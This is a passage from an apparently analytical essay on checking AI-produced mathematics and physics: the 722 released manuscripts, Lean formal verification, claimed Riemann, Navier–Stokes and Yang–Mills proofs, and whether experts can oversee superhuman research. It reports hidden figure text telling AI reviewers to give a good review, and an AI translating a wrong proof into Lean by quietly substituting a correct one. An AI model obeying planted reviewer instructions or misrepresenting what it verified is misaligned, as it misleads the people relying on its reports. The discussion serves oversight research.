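The journal's referees may also not have known that the paper's main idea came from GPT-5. According to the acknowledgements, Hsu used AI models primarily to check results, format the text and explore related work. He credited GPT-5 with the main idea only in his companion article, a difference noticed by a commenter on the mathematician Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop*. Knowing this might have made a referee ask whether the test measured the right thing, though Oppenheim knew and still needed a second look to see the problem.

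### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the results.

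A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction from it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts but doesn't say whether they were from outside the company.

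A wrong sign is easy to understand once someone has noticed it. The mathematician Melissa Lee, writing in Information Age (2026), calls the error elementary and takes it as evidence that OpenAI had not vetted the papers enough. The error got through for lack of time and attention, and more careful readers could have caught it.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but that counts only the problems people had found by the end of the first day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspects there are more errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about proofs that have no formal version checked by computer in the language Lean. According to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results had such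 a version. Lee gives the number as 300, which is consistent with that percentage if each manuscript has one main result.

There is far more work than reviewers can check quickly. The gluon paper occupied four specialists for a week. If every manuscript needed as much attention, the whole set would take 2,888 working weeks, or more than 55 years for one person. Mathematicians could divide the work, but only a few people are qualified to judge any given paper, and they have other work. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. These hours are not comparable in cost to a mathematician's, but they make it doubtful that checking a result will be quicker than producing it.

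Experts therefore have to choose what to read before they can judge anything. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts.

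Readers also need to know how often the model failed. Suppose that it solved 350 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the rest. That would add about 37 false results, nearly one in ten of the total. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model could not solve. Comparing them with the published results would help mathematicians estimate how much to trust an unread manuscript.

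Some specialists couldn't follow the papers they did read. A senior colleague of Lee's picked a manuscript about one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, about one of the best-known claims, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". But the model may have been unable to follow the proof, so its answer doesn't settle whether the proof is wrong.

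This looks like a failure of understanding, and the reader's lack of expertise can't explain it. The problem may still be mostly presentation. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished articles. On the same day, the physicist Nathaniel Craig, then visiting OpenAI, posted a 123-page preprint about defining certain particles on a lattice, a grid that stands in for continuous spacetime. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest public model, had led the proof. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit found this preprint more readable than the 722 manuscripts, because Craig had written large parts himself and seemed to have edited others.

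Clearer writing makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't show that an argument is right. Woit had not tried to follow the details of Craig's proof. As far as Woit knew, Craig had never written about lattice theories before and was using the model in place of expertise he lacked. Craig consulted outside experts during the work and used the model to check parts of the result in Lean.

The release also had admirers. Michael Douglas of Harvard said it began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI had announced a month earlier. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. But the Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

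Much of this disagreement is about how OpenAI published the results and how useful they are, and less of it is about whether they are true. Douglas and Sutherland could both be right, since most of the theorems may be correct and mathematicians may still need years to understand them well enough to build on them.

The importance and novelty of the results are also hard to judge. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected the model had posed them itself. If so, nobody had been waiting for the answers, and specialists can't judge their importance by what they settle.

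OpenAI's staff had already made a public mistake about novelty. In October 2025 they announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. The staff had relied on a website where "open" meant that its owner, Thomas Bloom, didn't know of a solution. Bloom could correct them right away because he knew what his own list meant. Checking the proofs would not have revealed the mistake.

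### A preprint on quantum gravity

On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. It is the closest of these cases to the forty-page string theory paper, although it takes a different approach to quantum gravity. He had worked on it with GPT-6 Astra for several months, using about 400 million tokens. The paper has 54 pages and 34 figures, according to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*.

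Chandrasekaran studies a causal diamond, the region of spacetime that light from one event can reach and from which light can still reach a later event. He describes gravity using data on the diamond's boundary, which consists of paths that light can take. He first solves some of Einstein's equations there without quantum mechanics, which leaves a smaller set of independent variables, and then turns those variables into quantum ones.

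He claims four main results:

- The calculation of two gravitons appearing and disappearing gives a finite answer, where the usual method gives an infinite one.
- A causal diamond has only a finite number of quantum states.
- A black hole's entropy, which measures the number of its possible internal states, is a quarter of its surface area in natural units, as Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s. There is also a small correction.
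- At low energies, the theory reproduces Einstein's equations.

A reader can compare some of these claims with known results. According to РБК-Україна's *400 млн токенів GPT-6*, the correction to the entropy has the same coefficient that the physicist Ashoke Sen had derived by another method. This match supports the paper, because an error would probably have produced a different coefficient. But it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of an unknown number would have been, because Sen's result was available before the work began, and Chandrasekaran and the model could have kept revising the calculation until it agreed.

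The paper's limits are acknowledged in its text: it describes gravity without matter, it predicts nothing that anyone can currently measure, and one step about the states of the diamond is described in a footnote as heuristic, meaning plausible but not proved. There is also no Lean version for a computer to check.

Within days, physicists had reached very different opinions, several of which are collected in Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat*. Oppenheim wrote that the paper did not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and had solved none of the serious problems. Woit dismissed it as worthless and as publicity for OpenAI. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer said it contained nothing testable and overlapped with ideas others had already published. Kajuri was again more generous, saying the paper contained an enormous amount of material that would have taken years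 to produce before AI.

Nobody could have checked every calculation in that time, but the critics could reject the paper because their objections were mostly about its assumptions. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) summarises a detailed critique of this kind. In general relativity, the laws of physics don't depend on the choice of coordinates, and a quantum version has to preserve this symmetry. The criticised paper makes the symmetry an axiom but doesn't prove that any consistent theory satisfies all its axioms together. The critic also found no proof that the method leads to only one quantum theory.

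If no such theory exists, a finite answer for the gravitons does not describe anything. Experts had faced a similar case in U(1)^496, where every number was right but the theory was inconsistent. This time they asked about consistency within days instead of decades. Unlike the chemist, they knew which condition usually causes trouble in quantum gravity and could look for it before reading the rest.

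Woit gave another reason, which doesn't depend on the paper's details. He said he had looked through thousands of papers making similar claims about quantum gravity and none had held up. A chemist could use the same argument and would usually be right, but would also reject the first paper to succeed. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Oppenheim has a rival theory of gravity, and OpenAI employs Chandrasekaran and supplied the computing power.

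Oppenheim also had Claude review the paper, and it listed more than ten problems. This may be progress, since AI reviewers had missed the main flaw in Hsu's paper a year earlier. But a long list of faults is weak evidence that a paper is bad unless the same model lists fewer faults for sound papers. Suppose an AI reviewer reports a serious flaw in 95% of bad papers and 60% of good ones. Its report then multiplies the odds that a paper is bad by only about 1.6. The list is more useful to Oppenheim because he can check each item and discard the false ones, while the chemist would have to take the whole list on trust.

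Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. Retraction Watch reported that a biomechanics journal had published a paper with instructions to AI hidden in a figure. Tiny text, in the same colour as the graph, instructed any AI reading the paper to give it "a balanced but ultimately good review". The publisher retracted the paper after someone found the hidden text in a preprint. An expert who relies on an AI to read a paper may be misled in the same way.

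Chandrasekaran doesn't think AI can replace expert judgment on such results. Exame (2026) quotes him as saying that people are needed to decide whether a result is legitimate or relevant, especially where formal tools can't check the work. By the end of November, he had heard from a few experts who disagreed, and no journal had reviewed the paper.

### When experts already have an answer

Experts make mistakes even in questions they write themselves. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, each with a definite answer, that experts wrote to test AI systems. In June 2026 its publisher, Epoch AI, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error can be in a problem's wording as well as its answer, so fewer than 42% of the answers may have been wrong. That is still a very high error rate for questions designed to be checkable, and a string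 theory paper has many more places where a mistake could occur. If a sandwiching experiment used an answer key of this quality, judges' correct answers could be marked wrong.

Experts have done better when they could compare an AI's work with their own. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. The researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

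The authors were very well qualified to judge, because they had spent months on the same questions and knew which approaches were worth trying. They may have been hard on work that differed from their own, and two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. Still, the agents' technical competence did not keep the authors from seeing the weaknesses of the research.

First Proof, an experiment in February 2026, compared AI solutions to research problems in mathematics with mathematicians' own solutions, which were kept encrypted while others submitted the AI ones. Scientific American reported that experts were questioning several of the credible-looking submissions almost as soon as the answers were public, though proper vetting would still take days. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who was not involved, said that judging whether a proof is original is even harder than judging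 whether it is correct.

Oppenheim also knew from 35-year-old work that Weinberg's theory allows signals faster than light, so he had reason to question a test that the theory passed. Without that earlier result, he would have seen no obvious warning in the paper and might have kept his first verdict. The mathematicians reading the 722 manuscripts have no earlier answers to compare with for most of the problems, because the release was meant to cover unsolved ones.

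## Checks that do not require understanding the argument

Oppenheim had reason to doubt Hsu's test because it disagreed with a result he already knew. Judges can often check a claim this way, by comparing it with something outside the argument for it. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Someone can repeat a calculation by a different method, or try a formula in a special case where the answer is known. An experiment can measure what a theory predicts. The chemist could use any of these checks without following the forty-page string theory paper, but each leaves a question that only a person can answer.

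### How Lean checks a proof

Formal verification means checking a proof by computer after someone has written it in a language such as Lean. One reason mathematicians took it up is that referees could not fully confirm some proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and then said they were 99% sure of it. In 2003 Hales started a project to produce a version that a computer could check, and the project finished in August 2014.

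A Lean proof consists of a statement and a complete record of the steps that lead to it. A person or an AI supplies the main steps, and a large program called the elaborator fills in the rest. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from a fixed set of rules. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so users need to trust only the kernel.

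The introduction *Lean* has a simple example. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, one supplies k = 1, and the kernel works out that 2 × 1 + 1 is 3. To prove that the square of any odd number is odd, one supplies 2k² + 2k, because

(2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

The kernel checks that the two sides are equal, regardless of how anyone thought of 2k² + 2k. A proof with millions of lines is a long series of steps about as simple as this one.

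A kernel can have bugs, but it is small enough for different people to write their own versions in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. These checkers are much more independent of each other than a hundred chemists who have watched the same debate.

The kernel can't check whether a formalisation is faithful, meaning that the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary mathematical language. Some of Lean's conventions make mistakes easy. For the whole numbers from 0 upwards, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 because negative numbers aren't included. The rule a − b + b = a, which looks obviously true, therefore fails for a = 2 and b = 3, where the left side is 3.

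A statement can also be true only because nothing fits its description. No rotation group has dimension 494, so the statement "every rotation group of dimension 494 gives a consistent string theory" is true in formal logic, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. Someone who didn't know that no such group exists might mistake the statement for a discovery.

Even so, checking a statement is usually far less work than checking a proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents formal proof as a form of scalable oversight for this reason. For Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, a person has to check one short statement instead of reading hundreds of pages. The same piece warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

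### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no proof for people to read. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, and the organisation that develops Lean certified that the statement and the proof were both correct.

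Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard had proposed four questions to ask about any result "verified in Lean". Xataka applies them to this one:

- Is the statement the right one?
- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean accepts all of it?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Alpöge had not written the statement himself. The year before, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on adding it to Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even integer. Textbooks don't exclude s = 1, because the zeta function is infinite there. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the formal statement has to deal with that point separately. A number theorist can see that this exclusion is harmless. The chemist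 can't, but can see that specialists wrote the statement before there was a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof.

The other three questions don't require any number theory. Dozens of people compiled the code. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Andrew Sutherland's published checks included a rebuild on a computer with no network connection, which reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file exactly. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem in the code was the one in Mathlib.

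Several independent checkers also accepted the proof, one of them in 28 minutes. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the checkers worked on an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code. At least one checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Two longer runs with Lean's official kernel were unfinished on 22 November, but that kernel had already accepted each of the 175,187 modules separately.

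*Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that before these checks, James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, put the chance that the proof was correct at 98% to 99%. The Kepler referees had needed four years to reach a similar figure. After the checks, Sutherland put the chance of anything odd at about zero.

Nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet. According to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he acknowledged in his note that he had only limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. The mathematician Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand.

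Another claimed proof came out on the same day. Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, had worked on it for twelve years without AI. Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, thought the draft credible. But Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l'hypothèse de Riemann* notes that it had no Lean version, so it was too early to say whether it held. Masullo's proof therefore has to wait for people to read it, whereas the other was accepted in a day even though no person understood it.

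The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis, but formal verification alone does not meet its rules, which require publication in a journal, a wait of two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Mathematicians still have to work out which ideas in the 17 million lines are new and whether they are useful elsewhere.

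### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

Another of the Millennium problems asks whether a smooth fluid flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, becomes infinite in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that it can. Quanta Magazine wrote that a check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result. This time there was also a paper to read, and many people naturally assumed that Lean had verified the paper.

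Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they differ. They begin with a simple example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the original expression is 1 but this product is −1. When they asked the model to write their argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. Lean accepted the result as a valid proof of the theorem, although the written proof was still wrong.

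Bastounis and colleagues explain why this is likely to happen. The AI keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains a real error, a faithful translation can't pass, so the AI can succeed only by finding a different proof.

They then give two examples from the Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean version needs m + 5, so its lemma is weaker. In the other example, an estimate involving pressure, the paper and the Lean version differ in both the final bound and the method of proof. GPT-6 Astra confirmed each mismatch in about three minutes, but comparing the two proofs by hand was slow.

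Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The main theorem therefore probably holds. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger lemma in other work would be relying on a result that no computer has checked.

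They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Their result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out translating a particular paper faithfully, but it suggests that no fully automatic translator will be reliable on every paper.

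A developer could still use Lean to train an AI safely, as long as they reward only what Lean has checked. Persuasive writing doesn't affect whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof of a fixed statement. But if the developer also rewards the accompanying paper because the theorem passed, training does nothing to remove errors from the paper's explanation.

### Yang–Mills and the meaning of "exists"

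Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe every known force except gravity. The theory's predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians want proof that it makes sense without approximations. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists in this sense and that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence. The model had produced a written proof on 9 September, and the Lean version was ready on 16 October. OpenAI also claimed related results about quarks and about what it called a completion of the Standard Model. It published neither version at first, but gave the material to five physicists: David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had written the official description of the problem with Edward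 Witten.

On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. Mint reports that the five members had checked whether the formal version matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which they had not yet released.

This divides the work sensibly, since the kernel checks the steps and people who know the field check the statement. But the statement is much harder to check than the one for the Riemann hypothesis, which fits on one line and uses definitions that others had already written. Mathematicians show that a quantum field theory exists by listing axioms and constructing something that satisfies them. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) did this in Lean for the simplest kind of theory, a free one, whose particles never interact. This was a useful trial. But because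 a free theory satisfies the axioms, a complicated construction could satisfy them all and turn out to be equivalent to a free theory, so someone has to confirm that the formal statement excludes this.

Woit objected that OpenAI had proved existence in a sense that the official description of the problem specifically excludes. One way to construct the theory is to replace continuous spacetime with a grid and make the grid finer and finer. A compactness argument can show that some sequence of finer grids approaches a limit, but not that every sequence approaches the same limit or what properties the limit has. For example, taking every other term of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … gives either all 0s or all 1s, so there are two possible limits, and neither describes the whole sequence.

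The official description accepts compactness as a solution only if the author also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms. Woit says OpenAI's proof is exactly the kind this excludes and that nobody has separately established the mass gap or anything comparable.

According to Mint, the committee judged that the proof had solved the existence part of the problem. Witten called it a "very important milestone", though he thought the mass gap was probably still far off. His praise is compatible with Woit's objection, because a milestone doesn't have to meet the conditions for a prize. Rerunning the Lean code can't settle the dispute either, because both sides could accept every line of the proof and still disagree about whether its final theorem is the one the problem asks for.

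The committee's secrecy caused a separate dispute. The committee first said that before releasing the proof, its members "would like to be convinced that it is correct". It later explained that OpenAI had approached it with an important claim, unexpected and unsolicited, and that it felt responsible for checking such a claim before distributing it. It compared this with the checks moderators make before a preprint goes online. Woit replied that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so holding back the proof only prevented others from challenging it. Mathematicians who advise OpenAI on its releases had also called for immediate publication.

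Checking a result before distributing it is reasonable, but OpenAI would have had to delay its announcement too. In late November, acknowledging the controversy, the committee released the rest of the material, including all 1,147 pages. The manuscript also covers a theory with quarks and one based on the group SU(5). Woit noted that the committee's assessments mostly check whether the Lean version agrees with the written claims, and that the assessments for the two additional theories are highly incomplete.

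He also objected to calling the SU(5) theory a completion of the Standard Model, because it has no Higgs field, which gives particles their masses in the Standard Model. Lean could verify everything proved about the SU(5) theory without showing that "completion" is a fair description.

Within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups had used AI agents to turn it back into readable explanations. These may help physicists understand the proof, but translating out of Lean has the same weakness as translating into it. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone still has to confirm that the explanation matches the code.

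### Testing a calculation from outside

Many results in theoretical physics are calculations, and experts can often test the answer without retracing how someone found it. The gluon result of February 2026, for example, is a formula for an amplitude, a quantity that gives the probability of a particular outcome when particles interact. One of the physicists, Alfredo Guevara, had worked out an extremely complicated expression, but Harvard Gazette reports that he and his colleagues couldn't simplify it. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a simpler formula, which they checked by hand and tested against a recursion relation and a soft theorem.

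A recursion relation builds the amplitude for any number of gluons out of amplitudes for fewer gluons. A simpler example shows why this is a powerful test of a proposed formula. Suppose someone claims that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². The claim is right for n = 1, because the first odd number is 1. The next odd number after the first n is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 is (n + 1)², so if the claim is right for n, it is also right for n + 1. This proves the claim for every n, even if whoever proposed n² was guessing. In the same way, a gluon formula must be correct if it has the right starting value and satisfies the recursion relation for every number of gluons.

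Checking a few cases separately is much weaker. If someone marks points on a circle and joins every pair with a straight line, the lines divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. For six points the maximum is 31, not the 32 that the doubling pattern suggests.

A soft theorem can be used to check a formula for an amplitude in a special case. As the energy of one gluon approaches zero, the amplitude has to approach the amplitude without that gluon, multiplied by a known factor. A formula that fails this test is wrong, but a wrong formula can also pass. For example, any formula for kinetic energy has to agree with experience at low speeds. Newton's formula does, but at 80% of the speed of light it gives less than half the correct value.

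Someone still has to judge whether these tests apply. Physicists had sometimes assumed that gluon amplitudes of this kind were always zero, so an expert would want to know why the usual reasoning failed here. The tests also don't show whether the result matters.

In September 2026 Claude completed a calculation too long for anyone to want to repeat by hand. The physicist Matt von Hippel had challenged AI companies to solve one of the big problems in his former field, and one of his suggestions was a nine-loop calculation in N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a highly symmetric relative of the theory that describes gluons. Each loop adds a level of quantum correction, and the work increases steeply with each one.

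Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude which problem it was most likely to solve. They then gave it a short request for the six-particle amplitude at nine loops, and after that mostly told it to keep going. The computing time cost between one and two thousand dollars. On 1 September they sent the result to Lance Dixon, a specialist whose techniques let him check it.

Claude seems to have used known methods, which makes the result less interesting as physics but easier to check. Dixon's techniques make it possible to test the answer without following everything Claude did. As with the entropy correction in Chandrasekaran's preprint, agreement is more convincing if the condition tested wasn't used to find the answer.

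AI can also check human calculations in this way. Around the same time, Claude found a computational error in an appendix to a well-known physics paper from the 1980s. An expert who knows where to look can confirm such an error fairly quickly.

Some tests need only arithmetic. Suppose a paper claims that two complicated polynomials are always equal. Anyone can put the same random numbers into both and compare the results. If the polynomials are actually different, have degree at most d, and each number comes at random from N possible values, the chance that the results agree anyway is at most

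d / N.

The sixth-order identity behind SO(32) has degree 6. If the chemist tests it for n = 4 with random whole numbers from 1 to 6,000, a false identity will pass one test with probability at most 1 in 1,000, and three independent tests with probability at most 1 in a billion. This is almost as good as a proof for n = 4, but it doesn't cover other values of n. It also doesn't show whether the anomaly calculation needed this identity.

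### What string theory lacks

A formal proof must start from formal definitions. Quantum field theory has several sets of axioms, though physicists disagree about whether a given set captures the theory they want. String theory has no agreed set of axioms that covers all of it. Physicists have good rules for calculating what happens when strings interact weakly, and for certain curved spacetimes they think an ordinary quantum field theory supplies a complete definition, but nobody has a complete definition for a universe like ours. The claim that string theory allows a universe with positive vacuum energy therefore can't be written in Lean until someone settles what "string theory" means.

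A formaliser could instead write a conditional claim. In the KKLT case, the claim might be that a vacuum with positive energy exists if the terms left out of the calculation are below a certain size. Lean might verify this, but experts mostly disagree about whether the omitted terms are that small.

A more misleading error in the anomaly argument would be to define a gauge group as "consistent" if it has dimension 496 and its anomaly splits into two factors. Lean would then accept a proof that U(1)^496 is consistent, and so would every independent kernel. Before Adams and colleagues proved in 2010 that this group is inconsistent, many specialists might have approved that definition too.

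More mathematical claims in string theory are becoming practical to formalise. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that AxiomMath, an AI company, has translated the Stacks Project into roughly 16 million lines of Lean. The Stacks Project is a reference work of about 7,654 pages that is especially important for algebraic geometry. Counting curves on the quintic is a problem in algebraic geometry, so the translation should make those counts easier to formalise.

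The work needed to formalise a proof depends heavily on how much of its background is already in Lean. Anthropic's formal version of the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines, according to SiliconANGLE. That is about 100,000 lines per page, compared with about 2,100 for the Stacks Project. A formal version has to include the many explanations that published proofs leave out and the earlier work they rely on. A forty-page string theory paper may depend on decades of papers that nobody has formalised.

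Numerical checks cover some claims that formal proof doesn't. String theorists can count the possible internal states of certain highly symmetric black holes and compare the result with the entropy calculated from each black hole's area. They can also compare calculations in N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory with calculations in string theory on a curved spacetime, because they believe the two theories are equivalent.

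| Claim | Formal proof | Numerical check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth-order identity for SO(32) | Possible | Put random numbers into both sides | Whether the anomaly depends on this identity |
| Number of cubic curves on the quintic | Possible, given enough background in Lean | Compare two independent counts | What the number counts |
| Entropy of certain black holes | Possible for parts of the counting | Compare the count with the area formula | Whether the counted states are those of the black hole |
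| Equivalence of N = 4 theory and strings | No complete formal statement yet | Compare particular quantities calculated on both sides | How far agreement in special cases supports the general claim |
| A KKLT vacuum with positive energy | Only if the proof assumes that the approximations hold | Calculate the energy for particular shapes and fluxes | Whether the terms left out are small enough |

Experiments can do little to fill these gaps at present. They can test a theory's measurable predictions, but they can't show that the theory is mathematically sound. Experiments supported Yang–Mills theory for decades while its mathematical existence remained unproved. In the traditional picture, strings are so small that producing their vibrations directly would take collisions roughly a hundred trillion times as energetic as those at the Large Hadron Collider. Even if a paper did predict something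 measurable, an expert would have to judge whether rival theories predict it too.

Without any of these checks, readers have little reason to start on a long AI-written paper. Woit, commenting on Chandrasekaran's quantum gravity preprint, said that if Lean has verified an important new theorem, a reader at least knows there is something worth digging for. He saw no comparable assurance for physics claims of this kind. His view may be too strict, because agreement with an independently derived number also gives some assurance, but a reader needs enough physics to tell whether the agreement is surprising.

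### What a non-expert could run or trust

The chemist could run many of these checks personally. Compiling a Lean proof requires a powerful computer and instructions, and listing the axioms it uses is also mechanical. A crowd is useful here because people on different continents with different machines are unlikely to have the same tampered software. Once dozens of them get the same result, another run adds very little. The chemist could also test identities with random numbers or compare a new count with an old one.

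Reading the formal statement is much harder. A specialist can reduce the risk by writing it before the AI starts looking for a proof. The Riemann hypothesis had this advantage. A new string theory result usually wouldn't, because the system that writes the paper often also decides what the theorem says. If the system's reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, training will favour statements that are easy to prove. If it also depends on the chemist's approval, training will favour easy statements that sound important.

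The organisers could also test the definitions on known cases, for example by requiring formal proofs that a proposed definition of "consistent" accepts SO(32) and rejects SO(31). The chemist could read a list of such results without understanding the definition. But this test would have exposed the faulty definition that accepts U(1)^496 only if somebody already knew that this group should fail.

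Debate may be more useful for formal statements than for whole papers. Alice could claim that a formal statement means the same as a sentence in the paper, and Bob could look for an example that satisfies one but not the other. If Bob pointed out that Lean sets 2 − 3 equal to 0, the chemist could check this in seconds and see why it matters. For the Yang–Mills proof, Bob might try to construct a free theory that satisfies the formal statement. The kernel could check that it does, but the chemist would still need a physicist to confirm that a free theory isn't what the Millennium problem requires.

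## Whether experts face the same gap with superhuman work

A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but a physicist still has to judge whether it proves what the paper claims. This works as long as physicists understand the claim. If AI systems begin to write string theory that no string theorist could have produced, string theorists may be no better able to judge it than a chemist.

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, raised this possibility. He doubted that even a giant team from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, could evaluate new string theory, whether they split up the work or listened to AIs debate it. String theorists judging superhuman string theory, he added, would perhaps be in a similar position. Written out as an argument, the analogy runs:

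1. Non-experts can't reliably judge new string theory, even with debate and decomposition.
2. Experts stand to superhuman research as non-experts stand to string theory.
3. So experts can't reliably judge superhuman research, even with debate and decomposition.

The claim about non-experts is probably true of most string theory papers, though nobody has tested it on new research. The closest evidence is that freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers on law and surgery did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Some results are exceptions because they can be tested from outside, such as the count of cubic curves on the quintic. Experts judging superhuman work would have the same exceptions, so the conclusion applies only to results that nobody can test from outside.

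The comparison between experts and non-experts is harder to assess and depends on why the chemist fails. A thousand chemists could divide up a forty-page derivation, but none of them could judge leaves such as whether the gravitino contributes −495. Experts would be in the same position only if superhuman work had leaves that no expert could judge. A result might have no such leaves and still be superhuman, because it is enormously long or because nobody would have thought of the key step.

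### How superhuman work could defeat an expert

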